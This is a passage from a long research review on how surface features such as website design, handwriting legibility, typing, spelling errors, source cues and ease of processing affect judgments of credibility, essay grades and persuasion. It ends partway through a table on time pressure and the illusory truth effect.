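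Fogg and colleagues suggest two reasons the figure is so high. "Design look" may have been their broadest category, so it included many different remarks. Participants also had little personal reason to read closely, and unmotivated people tend to rely on peripheral cues such as appearance.

### Noticing a feature and giving it a meaning

The comments are better evidence of what people notice. Fogg (2003), in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, proposes that a feature affects credibility only if a visitor notices it and then makes a judgment about it. He summarises the theory as a product:

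credibility impact = prominence × interpretation

Prominence is the likelihood that a visitor will notice a feature of a website, and interpretation is the value, good or bad, that the visitor gives it. If either is zero, the feature has no effect on how credible the visitor finds the site.

Fogg uses the theory to explain two conflicting findings about privacy policies. In a telephone survey in early 2002, Americans said that a privacy policy was vital to a site's credibility. Yet fewer than 1% of the comments in the Stanford study mentioned one. The survey asked people directly about privacy policies, whereas visitors to real sites rarely noticed them. In another Stanford survey, consumers scored the effect of a privacy policy at 1.21 on a scale from −3 (much less believable) to 3 (much more believable). If one visitor in 100 notices the policy, the average gain is about 0.01 points.

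The same distinction may explain part of the difference between experts and consumers. When researchers asked directly about sites that look professionally designed, the finance experts scored the effect on credibility at 1.71 and consumers at 1.54. Both groups seem to have seen professional design as a good sign, even though the experts mentioned it far less often. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just seven finance experts and a different group of consumers answered this question.

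The theory is unclear about what counts as noticing. If noticing has to be conscious, the theory conflicts with research on fluency, in which people seldom attend to the ease that influences them. Fogg writes that the process is usually subconscious, which avoids the conflict but means that people's comments can't reveal everything they noticed.

Prominence and interpretation are also hard to separate once readers have judged a page. In a 1999 experiment, typographical errors reduced a page's credibility more when readers had a greater need for the information. Fogg suggests that these readers noticed more of the errors, but they may instead have noticed the same errors and judged them more harshly.

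### Changing the design and keeping the content

In 2008, David Robins and Jason Holmes tested how design affects credibility using 21 pairs of websites, each pair presenting the same content in a more and a less attractive version. Twenty people rated the credibility of the sites with no time limit, and they judged the same content more credible in the more attractive version. *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites* (Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues, 2012) summarises the study.

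This is better evidence that design itself raises credibility than any count of comments, although the group was small and a single question measured credibility. It does not show why design has this effect, because an attractive version may also be easier to read and may suggest that its owner is more careful.

A later study gives weaker evidence that design affects credibility because it compared different sites. Robins, Holmes and Stansbury (2010), in *Consumer health information on the Web*, had people rate the designs of 31 health sites after a very brief look and then judge how credible the sites were. Sites with high design ratings tended to get high credibility ratings too, as Kelly notes in *Consumer Health Information Websites with High Visual Design Ratings* (2010), a review of the study. But a respected hospital may have both better information and more money for design, so the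 ratings could rise together even if design had no effect on credibility.

### Judgments within a twentieth of a second

People judge a page's looks almost at once. Gitte Lindgaard and colleagues (2006) showed participants homepages for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to read much. Ratings of visual appeal after 50 milliseconds correlated at 0.97 with ratings after 500 milliseconds.

The figure could be this high even if individual opinions changed between ratings, because the researchers correlated averages across participants. Suppose that half of the variation in each person's ratings reflects shared taste and half is random noise. One person's first and second ratings of the same pages would then correlate at only 0.5, but the averages of 22 people's ratings would correlate at about 0.96. Albert, Gribbons and Almadas found a similar gap in 2009, when they asked 64 people to rate their trust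 in sites shown twice, for 50 milliseconds each time. According to Tuch and colleagues, the average ratings from the two showings were significantly correlated, but only about half of the participants were consistent.

Tuch and colleagues investigated what makes a page appealing so quickly. They showed 59 people screenshots of company homepages for between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds. A pattern of random black and white pixels then replaced each page, because an image otherwise persists in perception for about a quarter of a second. Participants rated the beauty of each page from 1 to 9. These were the averages after 50 milliseconds:

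| | Simple pages | Complex pages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of company sites | 5.52 | 4.59 |
| Not typical | 4.34 | 4.38 |

People rated simpler pages as more beautiful only if the pages also looked like typical company sites. In a second experiment, with 82 people, simplicity and typicality both affected ratings after 17 milliseconds, though the effect of typicality was weaker than at 33 or 50 milliseconds. The experiments used real pages that differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from the results which colours, shapes or arrangements mattered.

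These ratings measure beauty, not credibility. Lindgaard likewise told Website Optimization that the data from the 2006 study showed only how quickly people decide whether they like a page.

In one experiment in *An exploration of relations between visual appeal, trustworthiness and perceived usability*, Lindgaard, Dudek and colleagues (2011) showed 48 people homepages for 50 milliseconds and had them rate the pages' appeal, trustworthiness and usability. According to Tuch and colleagues, appeal largely determined all three ratings. This is unsurprising, because participants had seen little except the pages' appearance. They could not have known how usable a site was without using it, and *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* warns against treating such early ratings as a measure of what people later experience. First impressions of trust may be just as poor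 a guide to what visitors believe after reading the page.

### Ease, liking or a reasonable inference

Good design might raise credibility by making a page easier to process. This fits the beauty ratings, since a simple page has less to take in and a typical one matches what visitors expect. But Tuch and colleagues did not measure ease, and a feature that makes a page beautiful may not make it believable. In Vogel and colleagues' experiments, strong contrast made statements look much prettier but seem only slightly truer. Ease also doesn't readily explain the complaints about slick sites, which were presumably no harder to read than the others.

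Visitors may instead like an attractive page and let that feeling influence their other judgments of it. Fogg and colleagues favour this explanation, and compare it with research in which people found physically attractive speakers more credible. The ratings after 50 milliseconds also fit it well. But liking alone does not explain every judgment. One consumer in the Stanford study described a page from the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, as more boring than its rival and counted this in its favour, reasoning that a truly scientific site ought to look boring.

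A third possibility is that visitors treat design as evidence about the site's owner. Good design takes money and effort, so an owner who has taken care over the page may have been careful with the facts too. Many comments in the Stanford study followed this reasoning. One person thought a site looked as if "some adolescent boys in a garage threw this together", and another thought someone had made it in five minutes. The same reasoning can count against a polished site if the polish suggests the owner mainly wants to sell something.

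These comments may only be justifications for a dislike that came first. Still, an inference about the owner explains why visitors distrusted both shoddy and slick sites, which neither ease nor liking does on its own. The inference also seems to have been fairly sound in 2002. If consumers relied heavily on design, and design had been unrelated to quality, their rankings should not have matched the experts' so closely. (Both groups may of course have recognised the same famous names.)

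An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers would show all participants the same attractive page, but tell half that its owner had paid a designer for months of work and the other half that a free AI tool had produced it in a minute. If people treat design as evidence of care, those told about the AI tool should trust the page less. If ease or liking is responsible, what participants are told should make little difference.

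AI tools can build polished websites cheaply, so a polished design should become weaker evidence that a site's owner has invested in it. Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com likewise became a weaker signal when AI could write them. Employers there seem to have adjusted, but it is an open question whether website visitors have.

### Leaving the site to check it

Visitors can rely less on appearance if they find out who runs a site. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew studied how people do this by watching ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites.

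In one task, participants compared pages about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States and has tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a far smaller group that broke away in 2002 after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's page more reliable. Most of the students chose the College's page, and many of the historians thought both were reliable.

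The students and historians tended to read "vertically", staying on a site to examine its contents. Official-looking logos and domain names, which a site's owner can easily arrange, often misled them. The fact-checkers read "laterally", looking quickly at a page and then opening new tabs to search for what other sources said about the organisation. They reached better-supported conclusions in much less time.

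The historians struggled even though they evaluate documents for a living. Close reading did not help them much, because a site's owner decides what to put on a page and what to leave out. The fact-checkers differed from the other groups in training and experience as well as in their use of lateral reading, so the comparison can't show how much better the students would have done by adopting it. But the health experts of 2002 relied most on what they already knew about the reputations of the organisations behind the sites, and a visitor without that knowledge can look it up by reading laterally.

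## Handwriting, typing and neatness in essay grading

Essay grading is a demanding test of whether presentation affects judgments of quality, because teachers have to read the text and often follow a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark. Researchers can copy one essay in neat and messy handwriting, or type it out with every mistake intact, and give the versions to different markers.

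### Neat and messy handwriting

In 1927, James had teachers mark four average compositions by high school students, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, the teachers marked the same compositions with the handwriting quality swapped. The versions in good handwriting scored 9 points higher, according to *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011). In 1979, Bull and Stevens had 48 teachers mark student work in either neat handwriting or poor but legible handwriting. The poor handwriting lowered marks, with an effect size of 0.54.

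Graham and colleagues combined nine comparisons of more and less legible versions of the same essays in a meta-analysis. The less legible versions scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.05). The difference was 1.03 standard deviations for school students' essays and 0.39 for university students' essays. If essays are marked out of 100 and the standard deviation of the marks is 10, poor handwriting lowers the mark by about 8 on average, or by about 10 for a school student and 4 for a university student.

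Graham and colleagues also estimate that poor handwriting would drop a typical school essay from the 50th percentile to between the 10th and the 22nd. This probably overstates the effect, because in many of the studies a large group of teachers marked the same one or two essays, so the standard deviation reflects how much teachers disagreed about the same essay. Marks across a whole class usually vary more, because the essays differ too, so losing 10 marks would move a student down fewer places.

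The results also varied widely, from a penalty of 1.30 to a tiny advantage for the less legible version. In some experiments, the handwriting differed greatly between versions. Among the experiments in which researchers had the handwriting copied, the two with the largest penalties, both by Sheppard in 1929, used versions rated 30 and 90 on a 100-point scale of handwriting quality.

### Whether difficulty itself lowers the mark

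Sheppard suggested three ways a messy essay might lose marks. A marker may give up partway through, guess a grade after a glance, or read the whole essay and think less of it. Only the last could involve misattribution, in which the marker mistakes the effort of deciphering the handwriting for a weakness in the essay.

Rainer Greifeneder and his colleagues tested this explanation in experiments published in 2010. Readers rated essays more highly when the handwriting was more legible. But when the researchers told readers that legibility affects how easy a text feels to read, legibility no longer influenced their ratings. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013), in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets*, suggest that these readers attributed the difficulty to the handwriting rather than to the essay.

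This is the most direct evidence that ease affects grades. It counts against the idea that readers missed words they couldn't make out, because the instruction did not make the handwriting clearer. It is weaker evidence against prejudice, since someone who had been marking down messy writers for carelessness might also stop once a researcher drew attention to the handwriting.

Readers might also take neat handwriting as a sign that the writer is a woman, and grade accordingly. Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012) examined this possibility with 132 students in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*. Legible essays again received better ratings in two experiments, and guesses about gender did not explain why. In *Processing Fluency in Education*, Reber and Greifeneder (2017) accept that several mechanisms may contribute but consider ease of processing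 perhaps the most important.

Markers' own handwriting may matter too. In a 1972 study by Huck and Bounds, markers with neat handwriting gave neat essays higher grades than messy ones, while markers with messy handwriting did not. Messy writers may find messy writing easier to read than neat writers do, which would fit the fluency account, but they may just be more forgiving of it.

### The penalty for typing

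*Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992; cited in later papers as Powers and colleagues, 1994) found that handwritten essays received higher average marks than typed versions of the same essays, whichever format the student had originally used. If ease of reading were enough to raise marks, the typed versions should have scored higher. Thirty-two students taking a pilot test for prospective teachers each wrote one essay by hand and one on a computer. Copyists then converted each essay into the other format, and the typists were told not to correct spelling or grammar (Education Week, 1994).

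Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, also found that essays scored lower when typed than when handwritten. They used 172 essays by American students in grades four, eight and ten. Six raters for each grade, nearly all of them English teachers, marked essays in several formats, but none saw the same essay twice. Each essay's score was the sum of two raters' marks and could range from 4 to 20. In grade eight, handwritten essays averaged 16.1 and typed copies 13.9. The gap was 2.0 points in grade four and 1.4 in grade ten.

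Every rater said the typed essays were easier to read, but they gave those essays lower marks. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that easier-to-read essays get better marks.

Graham and colleagues put the typing penalty at 0.48 across seven comparisons. Craig (2001), in *Rater's perception of handwriting legibility and word-processing in l2 writing assessment*, found that typed transcripts scored lower however legible the handwritten originals were, and that legibility itself had no effect. By contrast, Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, found only a slight advantage for handwriting, and it made no difference whether raters read the essays on paper or on a screen.

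### Visible errors, apparent length and higher expectations

Type may make mistakes easier to see. Russell and Tao asked two readers to mark every error they noticed in 30 essays. Each reader saw half of the essays in handwriting and half in type. The readers found an average of 8.2 spelling errors in the typed versions and 4.7 in the handwritten ones, although both versions contained the same mistakes. They also marked more passages as confusing in type.

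*The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (Russell and Tao, 2004) also tested whether correcting the spelling would remove the typing penalty. Russell and Tao prepared 60 grade-eight essays in four formats, including a computer font that resembles cursive handwriting. Eight raters who did not know about the penalty marked all four versions. Another four raters, trained in a way designed to prevent the penalty, marked only the handwritten and ordinary typed versions.

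| Format | Topic development (2–12) | English conventions (2–8) | Total (4–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 |
| Typed | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 |
| Typed, spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 |
| Typed in the cursive font | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 |
| Handwritten, specially trained raters | 8.78 | 6.28 | 15.07 |
| Typed, specially trained raters | 8.73 | 6.48 | 15.22 |

Essays scored 1.28 points lower when typed than when handwritten, equivalent to 8 marks on a scale from 0 to 100. Correcting the spelling raised typed scores by about 0.8 points. Russell and Tao conclude that visible spelling errors explain only a fraction of the penalty at best, because this gain was not statistically significant. But its 95% confidence interval, calculated from their standard error, runs from about −0.1 to 1.7 points, so spelling could account for none of the penalty or all of it.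 Russell and Tao also left punctuation and capitalisation errors in place, which may also be easier to spot in type.

Another possible reason is that typed essays take up less space and so look shorter. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) note in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* that longer texts tend to receive much better ratings, and that researchers disagree about how much of this is bias. But making an essay look longer doesn't seem to help. When Russell and Tao used larger type and double spacing, average marks rose by 0.3 points in grade four and 0.1 in grade eight, and fell by 0.9 in grade ten, but none of these changes was significant.

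Raters may also hold typed work to a higher standard because they associate it with final drafts. Nearly all the teachers in Russell and Tao's first study offered this explanation. Four raters said handwriting made them feel closer to the student, and one of them thought the crossings-out showed effort. But no rater reported applying different standards until the researchers described the typing penalty and asked what might cause it. These explanations are plausible, but the interviews provide little evidence for them.

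Essays in the cursive font received the highest marks, above even those in a format that raters found easy to read. This seems to support the idea that a less formal appearance lowers expectations. However, four of the eight raters complained that the cursive font was very difficult to read, and some admitted to judging by general impression, so they may have missed errors that they would have caught in ordinary type.

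### When typing helps

The effect of typing may depend on how many mistakes the essay contains. *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993) describes a 1972 study by Marshall in which history teachers gave typed essays lower grades if they contained errors. Errors had no systematic effect on the grades of handwritten essays, which scored lower than typed essays without errors.

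Wolfe and colleagues studied 157 tenth-grade students, about half of whom wrote essays by hand and half on a computer. The researchers then copied every essay into the other format. On a six-point scale, the copies scored an average of 0.25 points lower than the originals, both when handwritten essays were typed and when typed essays were written out by hand.

Nearly 90% of the students on computers had run a spelling, grammar or style checker before printing their first draft. Their essays presumably contained fewer errors for typing to make noticeable, which would fit Marshall's result. Copying may also have lowered the marks. Graham and colleagues included only the essays that began as handwriting, so their average penalty of 0.48 leaves out the half of the study in which typed versions did better.

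Copying alone can't explain the penalty in Russell and Tao's second study, because the essays in the cursive font were also copies. Farnum and colleagues also compared copies and originals in both directions and found an advantage for handwriting each time. According to Wolfe and colleagues, though, the copyists left out obvious typing errors when they copied the typed essays by hand, which may have slightly improved the handwritten versions.

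More recently, *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (Canz, Hoffmann and Kania, 2020) found the opposite, with raters scoring typed transcripts higher than the handwritten originals for both content and style. The size of the effect depended on text quality, the number of grammatical errors and the genre. Teachers may also have stopped treating type as a sign of a final draft now that students type so much of their work, but a single study whose tasks and raters differed from those in earlier research can't establish that.

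The rule that easier reading earns a better mark is therefore reasonable for comparing neat with messy handwriting, but poor for comparing type with handwriting. Relative fluency might explain why typed essays don't get higher marks, since readers expect type to be easy to read and have no reason to credit the writer for it. But it doesn't explain why typed essays get lower marks. The more promising explanation for that is that clear text lets a marker examine the writing more closely, which helps a good essay and hurts a careless one.

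### Spelling, grammar and layout

Spelling is sometimes a legitimate grading criterion. The Massachusetts rubric that Russell and Tao used has a separate score for English conventions, covering sentence structure, grammar, usage and mechanics. Correcting the spelling raised that score by about 0.5 points and the topic development score by about 0.3 points, although the ideas had not changed. Neither gain was statistically significant.

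Older experiments give stronger evidence that spelling errors lower marks for content. In 1966, Scannell and Marshall had 66 trainee teachers grade the content of an essay answer. Misspelling 3% of the words lowered the grade by an effect size of 0.59. A year later, Marshall found an effect of 0.50 with 150 teachers and 5% of the words misspelled. Graham and colleagues estimate that spelling errors lower marks by 0.38, based on five studies, four of which asked for marks on content. They estimate 0.56 for grammar errors, based on five studies, three of which asked for marks on content.

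More misspellings did not always mean a larger penalty. In a 1968 study by Chase, misspelling 13% of the words in a university student's essay made practically no difference to its grade. The essays and markers differed between these studies, so they can't show how many errors it takes to affect a grade.

They also do not show that the errors lowered marks by making the essays harder to read. A text with 3% of its words misspelled is still fairly easy to follow. Markers may instead have taken the mistakes as a sign of a weaker student and marked the content less generously. That inference may have some basis, but it is a poor substitute for evaluating the answer itself.

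There is much less evidence about layout. Klein and Taub (2005), in *The effect of variations in handwriting and print*, gave 53 teachers compositions that impartial experts had graded at 80%. The versions differed in legibility, writing tools and decoration such as colour and underlining. Teachers let features they considered relevant and fair influence the grade, and overlooked those they considered irrelevant. This suggests that markers' beliefs about how much presentation should count can affect grades as much as how easy the text is to read.

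### Reducing the effect

Scoring content and language separately did not keep the typing penalty out of the content score. In Russell and Tao's second study, typed essays lost 1.28 points, 0.82 of them for topic development. Ordinary training did not prevent the penalty either, since all the raters had spent three hours learning to use the rubric.

Four of the raters received extra training on the typing penalty. They reviewed earlier research, compared the same essays in both formats and practised marking them. The researchers also encouraged them to keep a mental count of errors and to think carefully about what was influencing their judgment. These raters gave typed essays an average of 0.15 points more than handwritten ones. The confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.1, which rules out a penalty as large as the one among the other raters but not a smaller one. With only four raters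 in this group, their marking habits could also have affected the result.

Farnum and colleagues changed the training, double-spaced the typed essays and used new raters, but the gap between handwritten and typed essays shrank by only about 25%. Graham and colleagues describe this result as similar to Russell and Tao's, in which the penalty disappeared. That comparison makes the training sound more reliable than it was.

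Typing out every essay before marking would remove differences in handwriting and put all essays in the same format. It would also make errors more visible, so students with weak spelling might lose more marks. Graham and colleagues suggest correcting the errors as well, which would prevent this when spelling isn't part of the assessment. But they acknowledge that this is slow and expensive, and Russell and Tao consider even plain transcription impractical for large testing programmes.

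Exam boards now have to mark handwritten and typed exams side by side. Cambridge Assessment's *Handwriting versus typing exam scripts* recommends warning markers about presentation bias and promises training in marking digital exams alongside paper ones. But there is little evidence from real exams. Only 10 of the 94 sources in the British government's review *On screen assessment and mode effects* drew their findings from assessments that counted towards students' results.

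## Surface cues and argument quality when raters lack motivation or knowledge

Exam markers have a reason to read closely and usually know enough to judge what they read. Many other readers lack the motivation, the knowledge, or both. Two closely related theories of persuasion predict that surface features will influence these readers more.

### Two theories of how closely people examine a message

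In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1986) argue that people want to hold correct opinions, but how much they elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. Elaboration is careful thought about the information that bears on an issue. People are more motivated when the issue affects them personally. Their ability depends on what they know, whether they are distracted and how easy the message is to understand.

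When motivation and ability are both high, people take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They compare the arguments with what they already know, and their opinion depends mostly on how good the arguments seem. When motivation or ability is low, people take the peripheral route and rely on a cue such as the source's status or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, so cues lose influence gradually as scrutiny increases.

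Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the two routes to persuasion with two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer. The other doesn't care or doesn't know the material, and falls back on rules such as "(a) is seldom correct". The second student may be thinking quite hard, but about exams in general rather than the question.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic–systematic model makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people examine the arguments. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, argues that people weigh reliability against effort. Simple rules save work but lead to more mistakes, so people examine the arguments when they think being right is important.

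The theories differ somewhat on how caring more affects people's use of cues. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues matter less as people examine the arguments more closely. In later versions of Chaiken's model, people can use cues and examine arguments at the same time, and those who care more may also search harder for useful cues.

Chaiken's first experiment provides only weak support for the theory. In it, 183 students read a message with either two or six arguments from a speaker who had either praised or insulted students. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, while the speaker's likability made no significant difference. Those who expected to discuss something else were more persuaded by the likable speaker, while the number of arguments made no significant difference. But an effect of the same size in both groups can be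 significant in only one of them. When Chaiken compared the groups directly, neither effect differed significantly between them (*p* = 0.24 and 0.25).

A second experiment, with 80 students, gave clearer results. Students whom the proposal would not affect changed their opinions by 4.68 points on a 15-point scale after reading one argument from a likable speaker, and by 2.18 points after reading five from an unlikable one. Students whom it would affect changed theirs by 2.78 points after the likable speaker's one argument and by 3.73 points after the unlikable speaker's five. The difference between the two groups was significant.

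### The comprehensive exam experiment

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) criticised Chaiken's first experiment because the number of arguments could itself serve as a cue. People can see that six arguments are more than two without considering whether they are any good. Petty and colleagues instead used eight arguments in every message and varied their quality.

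In one experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recording proposing that final-year students be required to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Half the students learned that the university might introduce the exam the next year, and half that it might do so in ten years, long after they had left. Half heard that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, and half that it was based on one by a class at a local high school.

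The strong version relied on statistics and other data, and claimed that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied more on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic post. The table shows the students' average attitudes to the exam. Higher numbers are more favourable, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

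| | Exam next year: expert source | Exam next year: school class | Exam in ten years: expert source | Exam in ten years: school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 units on average, and the expert source raised it by only 0.1. Among students who would not have to take it, strong arguments raised support by 0.3 and the expert source by 0.7. The effects of argument quality and source expertise therefore depended strongly on whether the proposal mattered to the listener.

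Each group in the study had only about 18 students, and the source's greater influence on uninvolved students was barely significant (*p* just under 0.05). The uninvolved students may also have paid some attention to the arguments. When the source was a school class, strong arguments scored 0.52 units higher than weak ones, but this difference was not significant.

The arguments also affected students' view of the source. On an 11-point scale, strong arguments raised the average rating of the author's qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6, while attributing the report to the Carnegie Commission instead of a school class raised it only from 5.7 to 6.8. A source's apparent expertise therefore depends partly on the message, so the two are hard to treat as entirely separate influences.

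### What more arguments and more words add

According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and number of arguments"), a Japanese explainer, in 1984 Petty and Cacioppo again proposed an exam that would begin either the next year or in ten years. This time they varied both the number and the quality of the arguments. When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments influenced students, but the quality did not. When it was due the next year, quality mattered instead, so adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive and adding weak ones made it less so.

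Readers may therefore prefer a longer answer because its extra points are good, or because they noticed how many there were without assessing them. If a writer adds six poor arguments to three good ones, the longer version should appeal more to a casual reader and may appeal less to a careful one. This prediction extrapolates from the experiment, which compared strong arguments with weak ones and didn't test mixtures.

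Studies have not always found an effect of the number of arguments. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, students read either three or nine arguments of moderate quality, and some became highly involved because they could vote on their own exam questions. Neither number nor involvement had a significant main effect. However, a main effect is averaged over all students, so an effect limited to uninvolved students could have gone undetected.

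Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested whether extra words could persuade people even when they added almost no information. They first gave 120 students two minutes to list facts they believed about preserving the environment, and two more to list things they had done about it. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology student gave three arguments against preservation. The long version of each argument averaged about 160 words and the short version about 77, but both made essentially the same point. In a pretest, readers had rated the two versions as similarly strong and easy to understand.

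The table shows students' opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, adjusted for their initial opinions. Higher numbers are closer to the position in the interview.

| Facts and actions listed | Long arguments | Short arguments | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest (39 students) | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Middle (41 students) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Most (40 students) | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

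The long arguments were significantly more persuasive only among students who had listed the fewest facts and actions. Strong arguments were significantly more persuasive than weak ones only among those who had listed the most. But the evidence that length affected the groups differently is weak, because neither the overall test nor a test for a steady trend across the three groups (*p* just under 0.10) was significant.

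Students who listed little could still recognise a poor argument. When Wood and colleagues asked afterwards how valid the message was, these students rated the strong arguments much higher than the weak ones, as the other students did. They apparently did not use that judgment when forming an opinion, or did not make it until asked.

### Objections to the two routes

A single feature can influence people in more than one way, which is a difficulty for both theories. Petty and Cacioppo build this into their model. An attractive person in an advertisement for a beauty product may be a simple cue for someone who is hardly paying attention. Someone who is thinking carefully may treat the person's looks as evidence that the product works, and someone in between may read the advertisement more closely because of the picture.

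This flexibility could allow the model to explain almost any result after the fact. But the roles lead to different predictions if researchers also vary the quality of the arguments. A cue should make both weak and strong arguments more persuasive, while a feature that encourages scrutiny should help strong arguments and hurt weak ones. Puckett, Petty and colleagues found the second pattern in 1983 when they varied how socially attractive the source was. The explanation is most convincing when researchers set or measure people's motivation beforehand rather than inferring it from the result.

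Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes. In their "unimodel", cues and arguments are both evidence, and people draw conclusions from them by the same process. On this view, a student who thinks that the Carnegie Commission knows about education, so the exam is probably a good idea, is reasoning in much the same way as one who thinks that exams raised scores elsewhere, so they would probably raise them here.

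The 1981 experiment can't rule out the possibility that personal relevance simply determined whether students used the evidence that required more work. A few words identified the source, whereas the eight arguments took some effort to follow. Defenders of the two-route view can reply that peripheral processing may also involve complicated reasoning, and that it differs from central processing in that people do not evaluate the proposal on its merits.

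The disagreement matters most for cues that take effort to use, such as a list of references, which does not argue for a claim but takes work to check. If all evidence works in the same way, motivated readers should use such a list more than unmotivated ones. Both views allow that readers who make little effort may still use features that are easy to notice, such as length or layout.

Another objection is to how researchers define a strong argument. Petty and colleagues counted arguments as strong if they had mostly produced favourable thoughts in a pretest, and as weak if they had mostly produced counterarguments, so the strong ones were almost guaranteed to persuade people who thought about them. The experiment is not entirely circular, because the pretest did not guarantee that personal relevance would change how much more persuasive the strong arguments were than the weak ones. But it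 provides little evidence about what makes an argument strong.

Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, separated how desirable an argument's promised consequences are from how well it shows that they are likely, which the pretest combines. Texts that promised more desirable consequences were more persuasive. An argument can therefore do well in a pretest because readers like what it promises, even if the promise is doubtful. The students in Missouri had no way to check whether test scores had risen elsewhere. "Quality" in these experiments means how convincing an argument is to someone who considers it, not how accurate it is.

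### Later tests of the pattern

Some later experiments support this pattern. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed students magazine advertisements that featured either famous athletes or ordinary citizens. Argument quality mattered more when students were involved with the product, and the endorser mattered more when they were not. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* reports two experiments in which one person in a conversation was visually more prominent than the other. Highly involved observers relied on the arguments whichever person stood out, whereas less involved observers judged more superficially.

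Findings on whether personal relevance leads people to examine messages impartially are less consistent. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls earlier results "somewhat unstable". It reports some support for the idea that relevance has this effect only when people know little about the topic, presumably because those who know more also have views to defend. Knowledge may therefore help people resist good arguments as well as detect bad ones.

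Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques also used the comprehensive exam in a 2009 study mainly about repetition, *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*. They told some students in California that their own university was considering the exam and others that a distant university was. The first group rated their agreement with strong arguments 1.47 points higher than with weak ones on a seven-point scale. The gap in the second group was 1.67 points, so personal relevance did not increase the influence of argument quality.

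This doesn't directly contradict the 1981 result, because Moons and colleagues asked students about their agreement with each argument rather than with the proposal. That may have led even uninvolved students to consider what the arguments said. The experiment also included only 39 students. If asking about each argument is enough to make people consider its content, people who rate texts point by point may rely less on surface cues than people who give a single overall rating, even if they care no more about the result.

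### Whether ease behaves like a peripheral cue

A clear layout or a familiar sentence could act as a cue, because people take ease of processing as a sign of truth. It could also help people examine the content, since Petty and Cacioppo list comprehensibility and repetition among the factors that affect people's ability to process a message. As a cue, it would make a weak argument more persuasive, but by helping people examine the content, it would make the argument's faults easier to notice.

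Moons and colleagues asked students to rate arguments, some of which the students had already seen once. Among uninvolved students, repetition raised average agreement from 3.78 to 4.57, and it helped weak and strong arguments about equally. Among involved students, it raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17 but made no significant difference to weak ones (3.34 and 3.20). The researchers argue that familiarity always favours an argument, but that careful readers also notice the flaws in weak ones. A second look may also have helped careful readers understand the arguments better, which would produce a similar pattern.

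Most research on the illusory truth effect uses single statements without arguments. In a study from Portugal, *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) tested whether the effect depends on motivation and mental capacity when people judge the statements. They asked 113 students to rate repeated and new statements from 1 to 7. Half were told to give their first intuition, and half were told to be careful and accurate. Within each group, some students kept a string of eight letters and numbers in mind while rating, and others wrote the string down beforehand.

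On average, repeated statements scored 1.45 points higher than new ones. Among careful students with nothing to remember, the difference was 1.03 points, significantly smaller than in the other three groups. Being careful reduced the effect only when people also had the capacity to think, and even then most of the effect remained.

A second experiment, with 62 students, tested colour contrast and found a different result. Careful participants with nothing to remember rated high-contrast statements as less true than pale ones, while the other three groups together rated them as more true, as is usual. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that the careful students noticed the colours and overcorrected for them. The reversal needs replication because each group had only about 15 students, but it fits the other evidence that people trust contrast less than repetition.

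If people rely on ease of processing when they lack time to think, time pressure should also increase the illusory truth effect. *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021) tested this in three experiments, each comparing students who had to answer very quickly with students who could take as long as they liked. The percentages in the table are averages for both groups.

| Experiment | Students | Time limit for the hurried group | Repeated statements judged true | New statements judged true |
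|---|---|---|---|---|
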